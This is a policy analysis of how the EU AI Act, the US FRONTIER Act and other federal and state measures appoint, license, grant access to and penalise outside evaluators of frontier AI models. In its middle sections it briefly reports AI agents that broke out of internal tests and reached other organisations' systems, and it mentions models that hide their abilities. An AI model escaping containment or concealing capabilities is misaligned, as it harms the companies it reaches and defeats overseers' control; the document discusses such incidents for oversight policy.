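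Developers can object to an expert but cannot veto one. They may submit reasoned observations that the expert does not meet the criteria, and the Commission may end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not. The Commission may also end the appointment if a change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. This differs substantially from OpenAI's reported practice of approving many of its assessors itself.

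The rules cover an expert's later work less fully. The expert must remain independent throughout the appointment and keep the developer's secrets under Article 78 of the Act and Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. But the implementing regulation does not require experts to report a later job with a competitor. It is stricter with the outside lawyers and technical experts whom a developer hires to read the unredacted case file against it, who must tell the Commission if they join that developer or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it. It is odd that this duty applies only to those who read the file, since an appointed expert who has studied the model itself could leave with knowledge at least as valuable.

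### The fine for refusing access

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to provide access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

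A fine would take time. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days (14 in the draft) for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can also see the documents on which the findings rely, except for other parties' secrets. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the refusal. Each new request for information or access restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, and time spent in the EU courts does not count. Developers replace their frontier models within months, so a determined company might delay access until the model was obsolete.

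Article 92 does not let the Commission enter a developer's offices and take files, but the Commission has a faster way to apply pressure: restricting the developer's business in the EU. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the EU market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence supports this at first sight.

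The threat of a fine should work reasonably well on a company with large sales in Europe. It would have little effect on a developer willing to leave the EU market, and the Commission would have trouble collecting from a company with no assets there. These penalties do not apply to the experts, whose liability depends on separate secrecy rules.

### Experts act for the Commission

Under Article 92, the Commission decides which model to examine and why, and the experts it appoints carry out the evaluation "on its behalf". Appointment therefore does not let researchers pursue their own questions. A university researcher who suspects that a model hides its abilities can apply to join a list of experts, but cannot apply for access to study that model. The researcher can send evidence to the AI Office or a panel member and hope that they act on it.

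The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers apply for data from very large online platforms to study the risks those platforms create. The AI Act has no equivalent for model weights. The Commission may have good reasons for this restriction, since each additional project would create another opportunity for a leak and few people can do the work. But it means that the deepest access available under EU law is for enforcement, and researchers cannot get it simply because they want to study a model.

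Outsiders who want to choose their own questions must still negotiate with developers. The Act and its code of practice expect developers of models with systemic risk to involve external evaluators, so in July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the participants mostly liked the idea but raised some concerns, including how to score financial and management independence.

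In November the AI Office invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether public tiers of qualification would be useful and who could grade the evaluators, giving the AI Office as an example. It also asks how far developers should be able to redact or delay reports. A public grade would be a form of accreditation and might make it harder for developers to turn away a highly rated critic, but it would not oblige them to give anyone access.

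### Does the power reach unreleased models?

The main weakness of Article 92 for studying unreleased models is that it covers only "general-purpose AI models". The Act's definition of that term, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are "placed on the market", or first made available in the EU. Read literally, Article 92 gives the Commission no right to the weights of a model that a developer is still training and has not offered to anyone in the EU.

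The Hugging Face hack made this a practical dispute, because OpenAI's agents had broken out of an internal test. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had reached the systems of three organisations during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubt whether the Act covers such incidents, because it generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exclusion does not cover tests under real-world conditions.

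A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a broader view. The official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This makes practical sense, since an agent that attacks a real company is no longer confined to a laboratory. But the definition depends on whether the developer has placed the model on the market, and an accidental escape may not count. The EU courts may have to decide. Even if they agreed with the official, the Commission would gain access only after the model had escaped and affected the EU market.

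A different argument relies on the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already have on the EU market. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may arise from developing them as well as from their use. People familiar with the Commission's plans, quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This seems the stronger argument for a fine, because the developer already has that duty. It is a weaker basis for access to an unreleased model, because Article 92 permits access only to the "general-purpose AI model concerned". The Commission might obtain documents about the internal tests and still have no right to the new model's weights.

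Other statements suggest a wider power. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the rules cover the life cycle of models, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Stan wrote that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The power to keep a model off the market by interim order also makes most sense if the Commission can act before launch. But an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act it is based on, and a duty to manage risks throughout a model's life is not a duty to hand it over at every stage. Until a court rules, a developer would have a serious argument for refusing access to an unreleased model.

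Article 92 is more useful after a launch. Developers of closed models keep the weights secret even after release, so outsiders still can't examine the models' internals. The Commission could appoint experts to do so and then apply what they learned to the developer's next model. That would be too late to prevent harm from the first release. A developer could also delay when the Commission's power clearly applies by launching outside the EU first.

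### Enforcement so far

No evaluation under Article 92 had become public by early December 2026. The Commission had started with requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

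The hacks then became the main subject. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control over models, how well people can monitor them, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission's short account of the meeting mentions no qualified alert. On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon. She said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, and which models were involved.

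The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg then reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. Formal proceedings can lead to a fine, but they are separate from an evaluation. The Commission can evaluate a model before it opens proceedings, or fine a developer from documents alone.

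The Commission also has political reasons to move slowly. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and both developers under scrutiny are American. Before the powers took effect, a Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers, while researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

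The AI Office has meanwhile strengthened its technical staff. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* reports that Abate, an Oxford professor, will support the office's work on testing and evaluating models. In early November the Commission still listed him as a member of the scientific panel, so he could in theory vote on an alert and then advise the office that must respond to it. A first evaluation would test such arrangements and show whether the Commission is prepared to ask a developer for a model's weights.

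## US bills and state laws that license or register evaluators

The main US proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create a licensed profession of evaluators, whereas the EU appoints experts to examine a particular model. The US government would decide which organisations are fit to assess AI developers, and each of the largest developers would have to hire one. The bill calls these organisations independent verification organisations (IVOs). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Two other federal bills would have government agencies run the tests, and California and Illinois have taken their own approaches.

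### Which developers would need an IVO

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. It sorts their developers by revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliated companies. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. Only very large developers must retain a licensed IVO.

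A developer must meet both conditions to be covered, so a company that spent $12 billion on training but earned only $1 billion would not need an IVO, however dangerous its models were. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, presents the narrow scope as an advantage. He says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill targets only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models and spares startups.

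The duty would begin a year after the government licenses the first IVO with room for a client, or 90 days after a developer becomes very large, whichever is later. If no applicant qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin. The bill seems to have been written with a shortage in mind, since it requires an annual federal report on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what prevents others from entering the field.

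An IVO would judge whether a developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. These measures would be sufficient if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, through means such as a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control.

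The assessment covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models as well as from their release. This is a major advantage over Article 92 of the EU AI Act, which may not apply to a model until the developer puts it on the market. A model might still fall outside the definition early on because its training hasn't yet used enough computing power. But the IVO works continuously, so it would already be inside the company when the model crossed the threshold.

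### Getting and losing a licence

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences and have 180 days to write the detailed rules. An applicant would submit a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks and methods it will use to assess a developer
- how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them
- how its methods will keep up with changes in the technology
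- any subcontractors it intends to use
- the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors

The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of safety. Read literally, this standard is very demanding, because an assessor can find problems and recommend solutions but only the developer can make the model safe.

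The bill leaves the definition of "independence" to the regulations, which must include rules on conflicts of interest and the disclosure of funding. Those rules would determine whether evaluators with ties to developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, could qualify. Strict rules could exclude the organisations that know the field best, while loose rules could admit firms that get most of their income from developers.

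The list of what applicants must show does not include security, so they need not describe how they would protect a copy of the weights, vet their staff or detect a leak. The Under Secretary could add such requirements, because the bill permits any other rules reasonably necessary for licensing. The bill also requires a secure process for handling assessment reports and other sensitive information. But as written, the licence would mainly certify that an IVO is competent and independent. A developer deciding whether to share its weights would also want to know whether the IVO can keep them safe.

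The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on any of six findings:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change in circumstances compromises its independence from the industry.
- A model it verified turns out not to be acceptably safe.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its obligations under section 5, the part of the bill on IVOs.

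An IVO can avoid revocation over an unsafe model by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a strong reason to put their concerns in writing. It could also lead them to report every minor doubt, which would make serious warnings harder to spot.

Leaking secrets is not a separate ground for revocation, but it would probably count as a failure to meet obligations under section 5, because the bill's rule on subcontractors lists confidentiality among those obligations. The penalty could then be too severe for small mistakes. This ground does not require the failure to be serious, so the whole organisation could in theory lose its licence because an assistant sent one confidential page to the wrong address.

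### Access to "systems", with no mention of weights

Section 5(e) requires the developer to give its IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, and to all other information "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The IVO's report must describe any material limit on its access. A developer could no longer refuse access just because it found the request inconvenient or the IVO too critical.

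It is unclear whether this includes the model's weights. "Systems" and "all other information" are broad enough to cover them, and an IVO could argue that it cannot judge safeguards against deception without examining the model's internals. The developer could reply that the IVO's task is to assess the company's framework and practices, and that documents, interviews and ordinary queries are enough for that.

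Section 9 of the bill may help the developer's argument. It would prevent states from requiring developers to give outside assessors access to "an AI model, model weights, training data, source code" and similar materials. Because section 9 names model weights and section 5(e) does not, a court might conclude that the drafters left them out of section 5(e) on purpose. IVOs would then have no federal right to the weights, and states could not create one. Adding "model weights" to section 5(e) would settle the question, and the clause would still limit access to what is reasonably necessary.

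The bill also lacks a quick way to resolve disputes over access. The IVO could refer a refusal to the US Attorney General, who could sue for a penalty and an injunction, but a lawsuit could last longer than the model remains useful. The bill has a faster process for disputes over redactions to published reports, in which certain officials may ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction and must get a decision within 30 days. A similar process for access disputes would make the right of access much more useful.

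A licence also would not entitle its holder to examine any particular developer, because the developer chooses which licensed IVO to retain. The Under Secretary can order extra assessments, for instance after a serious incident, but the bill does not expressly let that official choose the IVO. An evaluator with a reputation for harsh reports could hold a licence and have no clients. University researchers who want to investigate their own questions would gain little unless an IVO hired them.

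### Secrecy on the developer's terms

Section 5(e) of the bill lets a developer impose "reasonable security protocols and confidentiality requirements" on IVOs if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. An IVO could cite the words "narrowly tailored" to challenge overly broad terms, a legal argument that evaluators lack when they negotiate an ordinary contract today. The bill imposes no general duty of secrecy on IVOs, so the terms would come from the developer and could differ from one company to the next.

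The terms could not keep an IVO's findings from the government, because an IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then publishes a redacted version. This would improve on the 2026 agreements, under which evaluators need the developer's permission to share confidential evidence with anyone.

An IVO can subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, such as a biosecurity group, but remains responsible for the whole assessment. For its part of the work, the subcontractor must meet every obligation that applies to the IVO, including the rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. Unlike an NDA, these obligations would bind a subcontractor that had signed nothing with the developer.

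But these obligations fall on organisations, and the bill does not require an IVO's employees to swear an oath or accept a personal duty of secrecy. An engineer who copied the weights would break their employer's rules and perhaps a contract, and might commit a crime under other laws, but would face no penalty under the FRONTIER Act. The bill's separate compliance audit comes closest to recording the individuals involved, because its report must list the personnel.

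### Penalties for developers and immunity for IVOs

A developer that denied its IVO access would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A year-long refusal could cost about $365 million. The Attorney General could sue, as could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive IVO reports. Some of the companies covered could afford these penalties, so an injunction might be more effective.

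The bill treats IVOs much more leniently. It prohibits them from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission in a report but sets no fine for doing so. The main penalty is the loss of their licence.

The bill's only criminal penalty is for wilfully violating an emergency order, which could bring up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both. The Secretary of Commerce could use such an order to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order binds the developer and anyone who knowingly acts together with the developer, so an evaluator who helped continue the suspended work might be liable. An evaluator who sold the weights to a rival would not commit this offence unless the sale violated an emergency order.

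Licensed IVOs would get broad immunity from lawsuits rather than new penalties. Nobody could sue them for losses caused by a catastrophic risk that materializes from a model they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed its obligations and the government's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. This definition of wilful misconduct comes from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other medical products used in public health emergencies.

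There is a good argument for some immunity. Without it, one lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt an IVO, and insurers might refuse to cover the work. Few capable organisations would then apply for licences. But the bill goes further than this argument requires by also protecting an IVO that carelessly missed an obvious danger. Victims would have to rely on the developer for compensation, and the IVO's only reason to be thorough would be the threat of losing its licence.

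The immunity does not seem to cover an ordinary leak. If an IVO lost a copy of the weights and a competitor used them, the developer's lost sales would not be the kind of catastrophe the bill defines, so the developer could still sue for breach of contract. It is less clear whether the immunity would apply if criminals used the stolen model in a cyberattack that caused billions of dollars in damage. The IVO might claim immunity because a catastrophic risk had become reality, even if its own poor security had led to the theft. The victims could reply that the definition covers only risks from the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model. Congress could avoid this dispute by excluding security failures from the immunity.

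Subcontractors may have less legal protection than the IVO that hires them. A small group of biologists, for example, would inherit the IVO's obligations, but the immunity clause mentions only IVOs that were licensed at the time.

### The audit that needs no licence

Section 4(c) requires a second, looser review. Every large developer, including the very large ones, must hire a third party each year to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. The auditor does not judge whether the framework is adequate, so a developer could pass by following a weak one.

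Auditors need no licence. They must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could probably qualify if it had already hired a few specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. Within these limits, the developer chooses its own auditor, and no public body has to approve the choice.

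The auditor's right of access is almost the same as an IVO's, but the developer has more explicit control over security. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. Its confidentiality requirements do not have to be narrowly tailored. METR and Redwood worked under similar conditions at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Such conditions are easier to justify for an audit of company procedures than for research on a model, which can be very difficult without notes or copies of the results.

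Section 4(c) gives auditors no immunity and sets no penalties for them. By comparison, licensing in the FRONTIER Act adds government control over who may do the work, broader questions, tighter limits on the developer's terms, and protection from lawsuits. It does not add a duty of secrecy enforced by the state.

### The June draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft by the same two sponsors, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dated 2 June. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have licensed IVOs. The draft would have applied to many more companies, because developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have needed an IVO. The same IVO would have checked compliance with the law and judged whether safeguards were adequate,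 two jobs that the FRONTIER Act separates.

The access clause is nearly identical in the two texts, except that the draft let developers impose "access limitations" as well as security and confidentiality terms. A developer could have relied on that phrase to offer only black-box access, provided it could defend the limit as a narrow protection for its trade secrets. The July bill drops the phrase. It still doesn't mention weights, but it gives an IVO a better argument that security measures should govern how it examines something, not whether it can.

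The July bill also treats IVOs more fairly than the draft did. The draft would have required CAISI to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified proved unsafe, even if the IVO had warned the developer. The draft had no rules on subcontractors. Its immunity clause was much the same as the July bill's, and like that bill it set no fine or prison term for an IVO that broke confidentiality. The draft's IVO system would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, which might have discouraged organisations from investing in secure facilities. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date for the system.

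### Bills that put the government in charge of testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed a very different system in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Energy Department to set up a programme to test advanced AI systems, and developers to take part in it. Developers would have to hand over materials on request, which may include the code, training data, model weights and details of the architecture. Nobody could release a covered system without complying. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, whereas the FRONTIER Act makes $1 million the maximum for each daily violation.

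This is the clearest right to weights in any of these federal proposals, but it belongs to the Energy Department. The bill mentions outside evaluators only when it requires the department to arrange "classified, independent third-party assessments" as far as feasible. It does not specify who could carry them out, how the department would select them or whether they would see the weights. It also creates no duty of secrecy or penalty for evaluators. Classification would provide much of this indirectly, because people generally need a security clearance to see classified information and can face prosecution for disclosing it. This would protect the weights only if the government could classify a private company's model, which the bill does not address.

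Within 360 days, the department would also have to recommend to Congress a permanent system that includes certification procedures and licensing requirements. These might later apply to evaluators, though this is not in the bill. As of 22 June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still listed the bill's September 2025 referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as the latest action.

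A newer bill would give the task to the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic intelligence and protects government networks. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would have 30 days to review the model and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

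Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is probably right about most current evaluators. But only the government can grant clearances, so the lack of them is partly a result of its own policy. His argument therefore supports creating a way to vet evaluators as much as it supports excluding them.

The main federal proposals differ most in who gets access. None of them both gives outside evaluators a right to the model weights and creates a new penalty for leaking them.

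| Proposal | Who grants evaluators their status | Access | Duty of secrecy | Penalty on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, assessment by an IVO | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems; weights not named | Developer's terms, if reasonable and narrowly tailored | Loss of licence |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | No public body; the developer chooses | Materials, records, staff and systems; weights not named | Developer's terms, including on-site review and limits on notes | None in the bill |
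| Great American AI Act draft | Director of CAISI | As for an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, but the developer may limit access | Developer's terms, if reasonable and narrowly tailored | Suspension, loss of licence or other discipline |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No licensing system; the Energy Department runs the programme | Code, data, weights and architecture, for the department | Classified testing; no separate duty in the bill | None in the bill |

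### Prospects in Congress

On 9 September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed six sponsors from both parties and no action since the bill's referral to two House committees in July. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The election may help Trahan revive the FRONTIER Act, but it is unclear which committee would lead. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own authority. To act, Congress would also have to choose between licensed private assessors and government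 testers, and President Trump's executive order of 2 June favours voluntary access for the government. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

### California and Illinois

The state measures use several forms of status, most of them lighter than a federal licence.

- California's SB 813 uses the same name, IVO, but makes the status voluntary.
- California's AB 1405 relies on registration. The 2025 version would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits that state law demands, and it would have let the public report misconduct.
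- Under California's Executive Order N-9-26, an expert group was due to report in November 2026 on embedding evaluators in AI companies.
- Illinois's SB 315 creates a duty to undergo an audit.

A voluntary status is easy to introduce because people can keep working without it. Its value depends on what it brings the developer or evaluator. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against certain lawsuits over injuries or property damage. That strong incentive might have persuaded a company to give an approved body access, but it would also have given the company a reason to look for the most lenient one.

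Registration does less to establish trust. It lets the public see who is doing the audits and lets the state trace complaints, but a name on a register doesn't prove that an auditor is skilled or can keep secrets. A developer would have little reason to give a registered auditor deeper access than an unregistered one. Registration could still be a useful first step, because a state cannot easily vet or suspend auditors it does not know about.

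An audit duty such as the one in Illinois creates demand for auditors and can bring outsiders into companies that would not have invited them. But a developer may comply by hiring an auditor who asks few questions, unless the law also controls who qualifies and what they may see. The FRONTIER Act's combination of a duty on the developer and a licence for the assessor is therefore stronger than either measure alone.

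That Act could also override some of these state measures. Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party auditing, and incident reporting. Illinois's audit duty would be an obvious target where it concerns catastrophic risks, although the bill does not specify whether "new" includes existing duties. SB 813 has a better chance of surviving because the voluntary status it offers imposes no obligation on developers. AB 1405 may also have a better chance because its enrolment rule applies to auditors rather than developers.

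California could face the same obstacle if it turned advice on embedded evaluators into a legal requirement. But Section 9 leaves states free to set rules for the AI systems they buy and use. California might therefore require developers to host independent evaluators as a condition of selling to the state, though a company could decline the contract. The June draft would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years. Under either text, a state could probably give evaluators a right to the weights of an unreleased model only if Congress allowed it.

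## Which public bodies could accredit evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce license evaluators, but that office does not exist yet. The US CAISI and UK AISI are the government bodies that already test frontier models. They have technical staff and contacts with developers but very little legal authority. Other public bodies know how to accredit laboratories or researchers but do not specialise in AI.

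### What an accrediting body needs

A body that gives evaluators a meaningful legal status needs several things, most of which have to come from legislation:

- It needs the power to grant the status and withdraw it. Anyone can issue a certificate, but only a legislature can decide that its holders may demand access to a model or go to prison for a leak.
- It needs criteria that applicants can read. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If accreditation worked that way, a rejected evaluator could not tell which requirement it had failed.
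- Evaluators need a right of appeal to someone other than the official who decided against them, since losing the status could put a small organisation out of business.
- The body needs to be able to inspect an evaluator's premises, computers and records. A written security policy does not show that a copy of the weights is safe.
- It needs steady funding that nobody can cut off in response to an unwelcome decision.
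- It needs distance from the evaluators it accredits and from the developers they examine.

### CAISI's position today

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The department created it under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Congress funds it but has passed no law that defines its duties, so a Commerce Secretary can rename or reorganise it without new legislation. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although the bills before Congress use the abbreviation CAISI.

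CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with five developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements give CAISI's own staff access, but it has no legal power to make a developer admit anyone else. It can also publish advice. In October, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists independent external auditors among the recommended measures. A developer can ignore this advice or follow it using an auditor it chooses.

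CAISI could probably publish criteria for evaluators now, and a list of those that meet them. Developers might find the list useful, but CAISI could not inspect an evaluator without its consent, and the only penalty for a leak would be removal from the list.

CAISI is also short of money. It received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told a House committee in July that CAISI needed resources to attract experts who could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested they serve "tours of duty". This might solve the shortage of skills, but staff who expect to return to a developer or an evaluation firm are poorly placed to discipline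 such companies.

CAISI's independence from politicians is also in doubt. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Stanciuc reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

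Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money. The anonymous accounts do not show that anyone has changed a finding. But even the possibility of interference would damage an accrediting body, because an evaluator that lost its status after criticising a politically connected developer would have reason to suspect a political motive.

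CAISI also has ties to some evaluators. It worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A research body has good reason to work with such a company, but if CAISI became the accrediting body, it would have to decide whether its own partner was independent enough to qualify.

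### What Congress might give CAISI

The Great American AI Act, the U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft of June 2026, would have met several of the requirements. It would have put CAISI in charge of licensing IVOs and ordered the Commerce Secretary to establish the centre within 60 days. CAISI's director would have set the licensing criteria through public rulemaking and posted them online, and expert panels could have advised on individual licences. The draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and would have let CAISI charge IVOs and large developers fees up to the cost of the work.

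The draft's inspection powers were weaker. The director could have demanded an IVO's unredacted reports and supporting material, and the rules would have required IVOs to audit their own staff and leadership for independence. The draft did not mention visits to an IVO's offices or checks on its computers, though the director might have added them by regulation.

The draft also gave an IVO no specific right to appeal the loss of its licence. The Administrative Procedure Act, a general statute, would have filled part of this gap. It normally requires a federal agency to warn a licence holder in writing and give it a chance to comply before revoking the licence, and it lets the holder challenge the final decision in court. However, a small evaluator without clients might not survive until the case ended.

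A confidentiality clause could have undermined the licensing system. If a "covered entity" shared information with CAISI, the clause would have prevented any government from using it "to regulate an activity of such entity". This was presumably meant to encourage developers to speak freely, but the definition of a covered entity includes organisations with a demonstrated ability to *evaluate* advanced AI, which describes an IVO. An IVO that reported its own security failure to CAISI could have argued that the director could not use the report against it. A court would probably have rejected this argument, because it would make the power to revoke licences almost useless, but an explicit exception for licensing would avoid the dispute.

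The draft did little to protect CAISI from political pressure. The Commerce Secretary would have appointed the director, who would have had no fixed term or protection against dismissal. CAISI would have expired after three years, along with the licensing system.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety provisions in the FRONTIER Act, which moves licensing from CAISI to the Under Secretary. A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Its sponsor, Representative Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because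 nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte said then that Congress might combine them for a vote in December. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The next Congress may therefore have to choose again between CAISI and a new office. The president's executive order of June 2026 does not settle that choice, because its voluntary framework does not authorise mandatory licensing of models, according to MeriTalk.

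### NIST's accreditation of laboratories

NIST already has much of the accreditation system that CAISI lacks. Its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) accredits testing and calibration laboratories that it finds competent under 15 CFR Part 285, including some that test encryption products and voting machines. NVLAP can create a programme for a new field at the request of a government agency or private organisation, or when legislation calls for one. NIST could therefore probably start accrediting AI evaluators without waiting for Congress.

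A laboratory applies to NVLAP and pays a fee. Technical assessors then visit and compare its staff, equipment, methods and records with ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and with any extra requirements for its field. The laboratory must correct any problems they find. It may also have to pass proficiency tests, which check whether it gets the right results on samples supplied by NVLAP or a contractor. NVLAP reassesses the laboratory regularly and can make extra visits at any time. It can suspend an accreditation, and a laboratory facing revocation has 30 days to appeal to the director of NIST.

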